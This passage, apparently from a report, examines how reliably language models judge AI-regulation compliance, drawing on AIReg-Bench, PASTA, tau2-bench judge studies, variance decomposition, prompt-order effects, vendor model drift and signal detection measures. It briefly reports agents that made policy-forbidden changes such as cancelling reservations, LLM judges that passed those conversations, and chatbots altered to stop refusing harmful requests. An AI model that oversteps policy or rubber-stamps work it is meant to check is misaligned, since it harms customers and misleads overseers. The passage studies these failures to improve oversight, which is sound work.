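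"Accuracy" on this benchmark therefore means closeness to the median score of the three annotators. No court has yet interpreted these articles, and no official decision settles who was right about the credit-scoring system. The annotators differed most on Articles 10 and 15. The annotator who gave SafeRoute a 2 explained that Article 10 has few bright-line requirements, which made it hard to decide how low the score should be.

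Much of the disagreement arose because some experts gave higher or lower scores overall than others. One annotator had a bias of −0.917, further from zero than that of any of the ten models, and another had a bias of +0.600. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues reasonably kept them in, because dropping people after seeing their answers would have made the experts look more united than they were. A company that hires a single lawyer to review its file doesn't know whether that lawyer scores unusually high or low.

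The best model's kappa of 0.863 does not show that it is more reliable than the experts, whose kappa is 0.651, because the model's kappa measures agreement with a median, which is steadier than any one person's scores. If three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, independently of one another, any two of them will agree on 62.5% of questions. A fourth, equally accurate reviewer will agree with the majority of the three on 67%, and so will look better than the experts. A perfect reviewer would match the majority on only 84%, and the benchmark would count the other 16% as errors.

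### Replacing an annotator with a model

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, compares models and people on more equal terms. It leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model's scores are closer than that person's to the scores of the remaining annotators.

For SafeRoute, the three annotators gave scores of 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3. If the annotator who gave the 2 is removed, the model wins because its score matches the remaining two and the removed score doesn't. If either of the others is removed, the model ties with that annotator because both gave a 3.

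Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the test against all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none. GPT-4o failed against all three even though its score was at least as good as the removed annotator's about 79% of the time. That figure includes ties, which would also be common between human annotators on this material.

This is the best evidence that a model can stand in for a legally trained reader on this task, but it is narrow. The test used 60 of the 120 excerpts and three annotators. Its difficulty also depends on who those annotators were, since a person whose scores are far from everyone else's is easy to replace. Passing means the model's scores were about as typical as those of a member of this group, which includes people early in their legal careers.

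### PASTA's scores and three lawyers

Yang and colleagues compared their tool, PASTA, with three licensed attorneys who had six to ten years of practice. The attorneys judged 324 pairs, each matching one section of a model card with one article of the EU AI Act or the California Consumer Privacy Act. For each pair, they rated how relevant the section was and how serious any violation was, both from 0 to 5.

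PASTA matched the lawyers more closely on which parts of a card matter for an article than on how badly those parts fall short. Its relevance ratings had a rank correlation of 0.761 with the lawyers' median, while its violation scores had one of 0.626. The lawyers also agreed only moderately with one another about violations. Their intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the material instead of from differences between raters, was 0.594. It rose to 0.625 when Yang and colleagues added PASTA as a fourth rater, which suggests that the tool's scores were broadly consistent with the lawyers'.

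Some of the other figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. PASTA's violation score was within one point of the lawyers' in 94% of pairs, and its average error was only 0.284. But the lawyers saw little or no violation in most pairs, so a tool that always answered 0 would also have had a small average error. Where the lawyers did see a serious violation, PASTA tended to score it too low. Yang and colleagues describe this as conservative, but for a firm that wants to find its problems before a regulator does, scores that are too high would be safer.

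The choice of material also favours the tool. Yang and colleagues picked the sections that PASTA had given the highest average violation scores, so the study can't show what PASTA missed in the sections it considered clean. They also took the three model cards from the eight they had used to build the tool's relevance filter. The lawyers took 8.7 hours on average, or about a minute and a half per pair, compared with 20 minutes per excerpt in AIReg-Bench.

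*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) has a similar problem with lopsided scores. Its tool uses the documentation of real open-source systems to rewrite the Act's requirements to fit them. Five experts rated 37 of these requirements, and at least 95% of their scores for correctness and for completeness were 4 or 5. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a rating should be good or poor in 91 to 93% of cases, but with scores this high, chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement. The ratings are encouraging evidence that the tool can interpret real documents, but they don't test whether it can judge compliance, which it wasn't built to do.

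### When no evaluator beat "always compliant"

The most discouraging result comes from another kind of grading task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studies AI agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop in tau2-bench, a public benchmark. The agents can look up and change records in a database, and a written company policy limits which changes they may make.

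Im ran 2,160 of these conversations and had them graded in several ways. A language model judged each transcript as a pass or fail. The benchmark's own scoring compared the final state of the database with a correct answer. A simple rule checked only whether the agent was right to change a record or leave it alone. Two people then labelled a sample of 120 conversations, recording separately whether the agent had complied with the policy. The table shows how often each method agreed with their final labels on that question, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

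| Method | Agreement on policy compliance |
|---|---|
| Answering "compliant" every time | 0.688 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 0.671 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0.653 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.599 |
| Simple rule about changes | 0.595 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0.460 |

The first row involves no judgement. It scores 0.688 because the agents complied in most conversations, and none of the methods scored higher. The differences among most rows are too small to mean much in a sample of 120, but GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy scores clearly below the rest of the top half of the table.

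In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy did not allow it, and the conversation then ended politely. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, with and without the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model from 2026, passed six of them without the policy. With the policy, it correctly failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct.

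Several features of the study soften this result. The judge gave one verdict on the whole conversation rather than a separate one on policy compliance, and Im compared that verdict with the policy label. A conversation can comply with policy and still deserve a fail because the agent didn't solve the customer's problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without being given the policy, agreed with people on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 74% of conversations, compared with 57% for always answering yes.

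The human labels are weak too. The two annotators, Im and a colleague at the same company, at first agreed about policy compliance on 65% of conversations. After meeting to clarify the criterion, they labelled the conversations again and agreed on 74%. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.306 because both answered "compliant" most of the time. They settled the remaining differences by discussion. All the judge models came from OpenAI.

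Any claim that an LLM auditor matches expert judgment should be tested against a trivial rule, such as rating every control as sound. If experts consider 90% of a firm's controls sound, that rule agrees with them 90% of the time, and a tool that agrees 88% of the time may have no ability to identify the unsound controls.

### Why the results differ

AIReg-Bench and the tau2-bench study differ in so many ways that no single cause can explain the gap between them. The kind of fault involved is probably one of the more important differences. For AIReg-Bench, Marino and colleagues told gpt-4.1-mini to invent violations in the system itself and reveal them in the excerpt, rather than violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation. SafeRoute's provider discloses the exact percentages that count against it, so a model has to recognise that a disclosed fact is a legal problem.

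A real provider may never have measured the imbalance, or may prefer not to mention it, so the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Similarly, in many of the airline cases, nothing in the transcript looked wrong, but the conditions for a cancellation were never met. AIReg-Bench provides little evidence about how well models notice such gaps, although they are a large part of what auditors look for.

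AIReg-Bench also set a narrower question. Each model received one article and an excerpt written to address it, while Im's judges received a complete policy and had to work out which clause applied. This might be why the text of the law helped GPT-4o, while the policy made no difference to GPT-4.1 mini and made GPT-5.6 Sol reject good work. This is a guess, because the models and tasks also differ.

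Results from other fields fit the idea that narrow questions are easier. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded individual answers from AI models against a rubric. The two graders agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. However, Claude refused to grade 12 of the sampled answers.

A complete audit is harder. In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) had cooperating AI agents carry out a security audit under IT-Grundschutz, a German government standard. The audited company was fictional, and the government agency behind the standard had published a full set of expert answers for it. The agents did well at listing the company's systems and matching them to the right parts of the standard. They did poorly at deciding how much protection each system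 needed and at checking whether the company met the individual requirements, of which the standard has more than 7,500. Checking requirements is the step that most resembles the work of an LLM auditor.

Length made little difference to agreement. Im's transcripts had a median length of about 11,800 characters, roughly twice that of the SafeRoute excerpt but still only a few pages. In the main experiment, the judge saw shortened versions of the longer transcripts. When Im supplied the full transcripts, GPT-4.1 mini's agreement on policy compliance rose only from 0.672 to 0.680. Neither study tested anything as long as a real technical file, which can run to many documents.

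Disagreement among human experts does not explain all of the models' poor results either. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of the Japan AI Safety Institute asked five open-weight models to rate the similarity of pairs of AI policy documents on a scale from 0 to 5. Three researchers scored two of the pairs, and their scores were mostly close to one another. The models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. However, comparing policies is a different task from auditing a system.

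### Reviews against the NIST framework

No published study appears to compare a language model with independent experts on reviews against the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Of the two attempts described earlier, Bhaladhare's used assessors who had seen the intended range of scores, and Simons and Broniatowski's had no human scores.

As worked examples for their questionnaire, Dotan and colleagues scored published documents from OpenAI and the language-learning company Duolingo, producing human scores that could be compared with a model's. On measuring risk, they found that OpenAI's document covered only some of the areas that NIST lists and left out several that are central to its product, though it added the protection of children. Duolingo's 18-page standard for its English test covered most of the listed areas. Unlike AIReg-Bench, these examples use real documents with reasoned scores,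 but two companies are far too few to test a model on. And because NIST provides no scale, a model that matched these scores would show agreement with Dotan and colleagues' questionnaire, which other experts might not accept as the right reading of the framework.

Security standards are the nearest substitute, since they too consist of long lists of controls. *ReCon* (2026) tested how well eight small open models, acting as lead auditors, could judge whether a company's policies conformed to each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002, an international security standard. The best, Granite 4.1 8B, had a kappa of 0.528 and a balanced accuracy of 75%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on conforming and non-conforming controls, so a model that always gives the same verdict gets 50%. Four models stayed below 60%. A small firm might choose such models because they are cheap to run on its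 own computers and keep its documents private, but on this evidence most of them are not good enough.

Larger models' ratings can also be far from those of human assessors. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five larger models with human experts on 18 questions about cybersecurity scenarios, based on a widely used set of safeguards called the CIS Controls. The experts' average risk rating was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94. The five models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores were the closest to the lawyers' on AIReg-Bench.

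## Why the same system gets different scores

If a firm's hiring tool scores 72 out of 100 in a March review and 61 in June, the tool may have got worse. The drop could also come from ordinary variation between runs of the auditing model, from reworded or reordered questions, from an update to that model or from a switch to another one. The two scores alone don't identify the cause, so someone has to vary each of these factors separately and measure how far the scores move.

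### Variance components

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, splits the total variance of a set of scores into variance components, one for each source of variation and one for each combination of sources. Researchers usually apply it to exams with several examiners, and some now apply it to language models. In the invented example below, two models each review three systems twice and score them from 0 to 100.

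| | Model A, run 1 | Model A, run 2 | Model B, run 1 | Model B, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranking | 46 | 50 | 30 | 34 |
| Exam proctoring | 60 | 64 | 56 | 60 |
| Credit scoring | 86 | 90 | 70 | 74 |

The variance of two numbers is half the square of their difference. Every pair of runs differs by 4 points, so the component for runs is 4²/2, or 8. Model A's average is 12 points above model B's, so the component for the difference in the models' general strictness is 12²/2, or 72. The gap between the models is 16, 4 and 16 points for the three systems. The variance of those gaps is 48, and half of it, 24, reflects how differently the models treat particular systems. The averages of the three systems are 40, 60 and 80, with a variance of 400.

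Each of the last three figures also contains a little variation from other sources, which has to come off.

| Source | Calculation | Component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between systems | 400 − 20/2 − 8/4 | 388 | 81% |
| General strictness of the model | 72 − 20/3 − 8/6 | 64 | 13% |
| Model's reaction to a particular system | 24 − 8/2 | 20 | 4% |
| Repeated runs | 4²/2 | 8 | 2% |

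The first row contains the differences that the two models agree on. If both models made the same mistake about credit scoring, that row would count it as a real difference, because the calculation doesn't check their answers against a correct one.

How much the other rows matter depends on how the scores are used. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language models, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the items, from absolute error, which also includes anything that moves all scores up or down. Only relative error matters when choosing which system to repair first, and its variance for one run is 20 + 8 = 28. Absolute error matters when there is a pass mark, and its variance is 92 because it also includes the 64 for general strictness. With a pass mark of 60, the exam proctor passes both times with model A and one time out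 of two with model B.

Averaging k runs of one model divides only the last component by k, so the absolute error variance becomes 64 + 20 + 8/k. Its square root, the typical error in points, is 9.6 for a single run, 9.3 for four runs and still 9.2 for a hundred. One run each of four models uses the same number of requests as four runs of one model but reduces the typical error to 4.8 points, if the models vary as these two do. Agreement between runs therefore supports a conclusion only about one model with one prompt, as the tutorial points out.

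The shares also depend on which systems the firm reviews. If the three systems were so alike that their component was 8 instead of 388, strictness would make up 64% of the total without any change in the models. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how far this can distort a published reliability figure. When Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists, a standard reliability coefficient was 0.522, compared with 0.523 for the error-free answer key. In simulations with the model's actual error rate of 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. A vendor that advertises a reliability of 0.68 may just have tested its tool on a varied set of files.

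### Repeated runs

Runs differ because a language model picks each word from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable word, which should make every run identical, but the provider's hardware and software can still introduce differences. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

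Run-to-run variation can be small on questions about the EU AI Act. *TESSA* (2026) describes a customised ChatGPT that advises small firms on the Act. Its developers ran 100 scenarios through both the tool and ordinary ChatGPT, three times each. The tool's average consistency score was 0.969 and ordinary ChatGPT's was 0.976. The few variations were mostly small unsupported assumptions or differences in detail. The prompts were short scenarios with a request for advice, so a long technical file might produce more variation.

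Writing tasks show much wider differences. In *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026), five models wrote compliance documents under the GDPR. Their consistency between runs ranged from 0.49 to 0.92 with the baseline instructions, and three of the five became more consistent as the instructions gave more context. The same model's reviews may therefore vary more when it writes free-form findings than when it gives a score.

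### Twelve models marking the same essays

Nobody appears to have measured all these components for governance reviews. The best substitute is a study of essay marking. As in document review, the model reads a text, applies a written rubric and returns a number. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers mark 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on the 0 to 1,000 scale of the national school-leaving exam. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

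| Source | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Choice of model: general severity | 16.7% |
| Choice of model: reaction to a particular essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs | 7.8% |
| Differences between essay topics | 3.5% |
| Choice of model: reaction to a particular topic | 1.0% |

The three rows for the choice of model add up to 32%, about four times the share for repeated runs. Based on these components, one mark from one model would typically be 98 points away from the average mark of a large pool of such models. Averaging endless repeated marks from the same model would reduce that gap only to 88 points, while averaging one mark each from three models would reduce it to 57.

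The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below them, a gap of 219 points. Yet all 12 models' marks had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human marks, so a buyer who compared only correlations would have thought the models nearly interchangeable. The human marks came from online essay-correction services and are an imperfect reference, but they don't affect the 219-point gap between the two models.

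Sunkavalli also used English essays that two trained people had marked. Their average marks differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the average marks of 11 models spread over 15 to 33% of it. Eleven raters will spread more widely than two, but the models' spread was still 8 to 15 times the people's when measured by standard deviation, which allows for the different number of raters.

Nine of the 12 models needed only one run for their marks to reach the usual standard of consistency, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature, which Sunkavalli had set to 0.7. At zero, one model gave the same marks every time. Lowering the temperature barely changed severity, and each of the 11 models in this check stayed within nine points of its average at 0.7.

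The marks were consistent but still inaccurate. The best model agreed with the trained raters more closely than they agreed with each other on only one of the four sets of English essays. Subtracting each model's average offset, estimated from 100 human-marked essays, reduced the typical error on the Brazilian essays from 191 points to 160. The remaining error comes from disagreement over particular essays, which no fixed correction can remove.

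The study has limits as an analogy. The models had to answer within 100 tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room to reason before scoring, and essays are far shorter than a technical file. Severity measured on one kind of text also may not carry over to another. When the same models gave the Brazilian essays one overall mark instead of five part-marks, some became more severe and others more lenient, by up to 0.8 of a standard deviation of the human marks. A firm couldn't apply the 219-point span, or any single model's offset, to reviews under the AI Act.

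### Two decompositions from safety testing

SimpleAudit is a free tool that tests a running chatbot instead of reading about it. One language model questions the target chatbot over several turns, and another grades the transcript for safety. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) varied the questioner, the grader and the target to find out which one determined the score. They used eight scenarios in Norwegian, open models of four sizes as questioners and graders, and six targets. Three were altered versions that no longer refused harmful requests.

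The choice of target explained a larger partial share of the variance in scores (0.52) than the choice of questioner (0.28) or grader (0.25). A partial share is the variation due to one role divided by the sum of that variation and the variation no role explains, so the shares can add up to more than 1. Buyers would want the score to depend more on the chatbot being tested than on the questioner or grader, as it did here. But the altered targets differed from the others more than competing products usually would. Among the three unaltered targets, the partial shares were 0.86 for target, 0.73 for questioner and 0.69 for grader, and the margins of error for target and questioner overlapped slightly.

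Adding GPT-5 as a questioner and grader raised the questioner's share to 0.39 and lowered the grader's to 0.18. GPT-5 questioned the unaltered targets so hard that they all scored low and the differences between them almost vanished. In a document review, the closest equivalent to a live questioner is the designer's list of questions, and a list so demanding that every file fails would be just as useless for comparing files.

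Gautam and colleagues also ran every combination ten times. For the unaltered targets, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and an average of nine runs differed by 0.9. From this they conclude that scores settle to within about a point after ten runs. That test is too easy because the nine runs are among the ten. Leaving out one run moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, and a ninth of 8.3 is 0.9. If runs are independent, the average of ten new runs would typically differ from the long-run average by about 2.8 points on one scenario.

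Averages over many scenarios are steadier. In a trial with 36 scenarios, scores from single runs had standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 points for two sizes of the Norwegian model Borealis, which implies a standard error of about 1.5 points for a ten-run average. The larger version scored 1.4 points higher than the smaller one, a difference too small to call it safer. Its 6.0-point lead over Google's Gemma 3 of the same size is more credible.

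The grader mattered more in Messing's study, where three models judged 141 chatbot responses to hazardous requests from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall average, and the judges' disagreement over particular responses contributed another 16.7%. This does not contradict SimpleAudit's result, because Messing broke down the uncertainty in one average, while Gautam and colleagues explained differences between scores. In both studies, changing the grading model noticeably affected the results.

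Messing calculated that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A margin of error computed from reruns alone is therefore a lower bound on the real one.

More data can make such a margin of error more misleading. Messing tested this using language models in place of the human voters on Chatbot Arena, who choose the better of two chatbot answers. A 95% confidence interval from one model judge and one wording should contain the average over all judges and wordings 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, it did so only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result for that judge and wording.

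### The wording and order of questions

Rewording can have almost no effect or a large one. In Messing's safety data, wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the uncertainty, but differences in how the judges reacted to it contributed 12.4%. When Sunkavalli had the models mark essays again with a reworded rubric, their ranking from lenient to severe stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed a good deal in English (0.56).

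Part of the difficulty is deciding whether two prompts ask the same question in different words. On a multiple-choice test in Messing's study, four wordings produced accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the system cut off many responses before they reached an answer. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* similarly treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument, whose scores belong in a separate comparison.

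In AIReg-Bench, Marino and colleagues found that changing the prompt to ask GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" brought its average score closer to the experts' but worsened its results on all three of their other measures. With that prompt, its scores matched the experts' less closely on individual excerpts.

The most direct test of question order in regulatory judging comes from GOVLLM, a free tool that checks a chatbot's answers against legal and security criteria while people use it. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four small models that run on a laptop. They judged 49 chatbot exchanges on transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation and resistance to planted instructions. For each exchange, a model answered four yes-or-no questions, which were presented in the original order, in reverse and shuffled. Dussert compared the answers with labels based on guidance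 from regulators and security bodies.

| Model | Original | Reversed | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| gemma3:4b | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| mistral:7b | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Agreement on some individual criteria changed much more. Shuffling the questions lowered phi4-mini's agreement on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5% and gemma3:4b's on transparency from 80% to 55%, but raised gemma3:4b's agreement on privacy from 47.5% to 61.1%. Reversing the questions slightly raised phi4-mini's overall agreement, so a test that used only the reversed order would have made the model look robust. In two cases, gemma3:4b wrote free text instead of answering yes or no, which happened only with the shuffled order.

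The model mistral:7b was the most consistent of the four and the least accurate. Its agreement was identical in all three orders, both overall and on each of the five criteria, but the overall figure of 51.5% is about what random guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. A model that gave the same answer to nearly every question would produce this pattern. Dussert observed that small models tend to answer "compliant" by default, although the final prompt was meant to prevent this. In a separate test, the reasons mistral:7b gave matched its scores in 92.7% of entries. A firm that checked only for consistency and coherence, without comparing the model's answers with labelled cases, would have chosen it.

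The size of these effects is uncertain. Each criterion had at most ten exchanges, and Dussert puts the true margin of error for a criterion at close to 30 percentage points. A loss of 25 points means ten fewer correct answers out of 40. Dussert also ran each order only once, so some of the movement may be ordinary variation between runs. *MAWILE* (2026) describes a tool for testing LLM judges that avoids this problem. The tool has every item judged several times before anything is changed, then compares the effect of a new prompt or rubric with that baseline.

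Adding five worked examples per criterion to the prompt also changed the results. Agreement rose by 11.8 points for gemma3:4b, 8.3 for phi4-mini and 5.1 for mistral:7b. It hardly changed overall for qwen3:1.7b, but only because a gain of 43.7 points on planted instructions offset losses on other criteria, including 30 points on human oversight. A prompt change that improves one model's results can therefore worsen another's on some criteria.

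### When the vendor updates the model

When a vendor replaces its model, a firm's new scores may not be comparable with its old ones, even if the prompt stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays. A positive number means the newer model gave higher marks.

| Change of model | Shift in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
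| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They went in different directions, even within one product line. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and more severe with the next. The Llama pair spans a change of generation, so it is weaker evidence about routine updates. Sunkavalli reached every model through Amazon's cloud service, so some of each shift could come from changes in how the service ran the model.

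A drop of 133 points would be about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If a compliance team saw every file's score fall by that much between two quarterly reviews, it might look for a decline in its systems that never happened. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, warns that such drift is systematic, though it looks like noise in data from a single moment. Running the new version more times won't average it away. The customised ChatGPT whose verdict under the AI Act changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5 may be an example of this drift, though ordinary variation could also explain the change.

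The remedy is to keep a fixed set of files and score them again with every new version. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and the smallest shift needed about 100. On average, calibrating each version against 100 essays with human marks removed almost all of the false 133-point decline. A firm needs to score the files with the old version while it is still available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, before it had marked the English essays.

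### Whether newer models are steadier

Newer models are much less sensitive to order, at least when they compare two answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gave the same tests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both used in a 2024 study, and to five models from 2026. Each model chose the better of two answers, then chose again with the answers swapped. Because some verdicts change by chance, the researchers also sent the original request twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between the two runs. After this correction, swapping the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older models, and at most 6% for any of the newer ones.

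The newer models were not clearly more consistent from run to run. On a varied set of user questions, the older models repeated 95.9% and 95.4% of their verdicts. Of the newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98.2%, but Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated only about 91%. The newer models were also no less sensitive to an emotional tone or an invented citation in one of the answers.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Six of them repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the same user questions, a higher rate than any of the language models. But all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, up to 24 in 100 more than expected by chance. A buyer who tested such a model only by repeating the same request would miss this effect of answer order.

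These results concern choices between two answers, while an LLM auditor usually scores one file by itself. For single scores, an earlier study suggests that newer models are not always steadier. *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (Abdoli, Cilibrasi and Al-Shikh, 2025) compares three OpenAI models' assessments of 762 image descriptions. Scores from GPT-4o-mini, the smallest model, varied least, and those from GPT-5, the newest, varied most. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between the descriptions, which a more discerning model would detect.

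## Whether a strict model is more capable or only harsher

Suppose two LLM auditors read the same technical file, and one reports 32 gaps while the other reports 9. The first may be better at finding gaps, or it may just report them on weaker evidence. The number of findings doesn't show which, because either would produce a longer list. Signal detection theory helps to separate the two explanations when findings are yes-or-no, and the many-facet Rasch model helps when reviewers give scores on a scale, by estimating how severe each reviewer is.

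### Discrimination and threshold

Applied to a review, signal detection theory assumes that every requirement gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a gap. Real gaps give more evidence on average than met requirements, but the amounts overlap because a firm can describe a sound practice badly or a missing one well. The reviewer reports a gap whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Discrimination, or d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread. The threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both are calculated from the hit rate H (the share of real gaps that the reviewer reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of met requirements that it reports as gaps).

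d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A positive c means the reviewer is lenient, because it needs a lot of evidence before reporting a gap, and a negative c means it is strict.

In the invented example below, a firm has failed to meet 10 of a framework's 100 requirements. Three reviewers have the same d′ of about 2.56 and differ only in their thresholds. The counts are averages over many such files.

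| | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gaps found, out of 10 | 7 | 9 | 9.7 |
| False alarms, out of 90 | 2 | 9 | 22 |
| Threshold c | +0.76 | 0 | −0.59 |
| Share of findings that are real | 78% | 50% | 31% |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 95 | 90 | 78 |

The strict reviewer finds the most gaps but is no better at telling gaps from met requirements. The lenient reviewer would produce the same list if it lowered its threshold for reporting a gap. It does better in the last row only because most requirements are met, and a reviewer that never reported a gap would also get 90 verdicts right.

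The best threshold depends on how bad a missed gap is for the firm compared with a false alarm. If missing a gap is as bad as chasing three false alarms, the lenient reviewer is the best of the three. The middle reviewer is best when a missed gap is as bad as about 3.5 to 19 false alarms, and the strict one is best above that. A firm preparing for a regulator's inspection might reasonably choose the strict reviewer if it has someone to check the 32 findings.

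A more capable reviewer could find as many gaps as the strict one in the table (9.7) but raise only seven false alarms, which would give it a d′ of 3.3. A firm that planted ten gaps in a test file and counted only how many each reviewer found could not tell the two apart. It would also have to count the false alarms, which are complaints about requirements the firm had met.

However, ten planted gaps are too few for a precise estimate. A reviewer that finds nine of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, and one that finds seven could have a rate from about 35% to 93%.

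### Comparing reviewers at matched thresholds

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that when two language models grade text at their default thresholds, the one that detects more can be the worse grader at every matched setting. To compare models fairly, they ask each one for a graded score instead of a verdict, then apply the cut-off to the scores. Moving the cut-off across the scale gives a curve of hits against false alarms for each model, and they compare the whole curves.

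The usual summary of such a curve is the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen gap gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen met requirement. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. All three reviewers in the table have an area of about 0.965.

Chen and colleagues used matched cut-offs to test whether seven models could recognise scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. They edited claims in ways that did or did not change the correct verdict. With the cut-offs set so that harmless edits seldom changed a model's verdict, the models kept their verdict after 94.5% of those edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The models noticed more often when a claim had become broader, say from one river basin to all basins, than when it had only become more certain. The task differed from a compliance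 review, but a provider's documentation can overstate a result in either way.

The simple formula for d′ also assumes that the evidence varies equally for gaps and for met requirements. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the equivalent assumption for three small models answering factual questions, and it failed in all 42 conditions. If the spread for gaps is wider, d′ changes with the threshold. With a spread ratio of 0.6, within the range Cacioli found, the same reviewer could have a d′ of 2.6 at a false-alarm rate of 2% but only 2.1 at 24%, so it would seem less capable just because it had become stricter.

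The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Cacioli concludes that Mistral 7B discriminated better than Llama 3 8B, with a sensitivity of 1.97 against 1.39, but had a looser threshold. But Llama had the larger area under the curve, 0.773 to 0.713, and this measure requires no assumption about how the evidence is distributed. Mistral's sensitivity also fell to between 1.45 and 1.59 when Cacioli grouped the confidence scores differently, so the area is the safer measure for choosing an LLM auditor.

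### The many-facet Rasch model

Compliance reviews often give scores from 1 to 5, and a low score may come from a poor file, a demanding requirement or a severe reviewer. The many-facet Rasch model estimates these influences separately. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use a form that carries over easily to compliance scores:

log [P(k + 1) / P(k)] = θ − α − δ − τ

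The left side is the log-odds that the reviewer gives a score of k + 1 rather than k. On the right, θ is the quality of the file, α the severity of the reviewer, δ the difficulty of the requirement, and τ the difficulty of the step from k to k + 1. A higher α lowers the odds of the higher score at every step.

For example, a file might have a quality of 1.0, the requirement a difficulty of 0.2, and the step from 3 to 4 a difficulty of 0.3. For a reviewer with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are then 1.0, a probability of about 73%. For a reviewer with a severity of +0.5, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 50%. Because the file is the same, in the model the difference comes from the reviewers' severity.

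Software estimates all these values together from a table of who gave which score to what. This works only if the reviewers' files overlap. If two lawyers never read the same file and no third reviewer links their work, the software can't distinguish a severe lawyer from one who had worse files. The estimates are also relative, so detecting that every reviewer is too lenient requires an outside reference.

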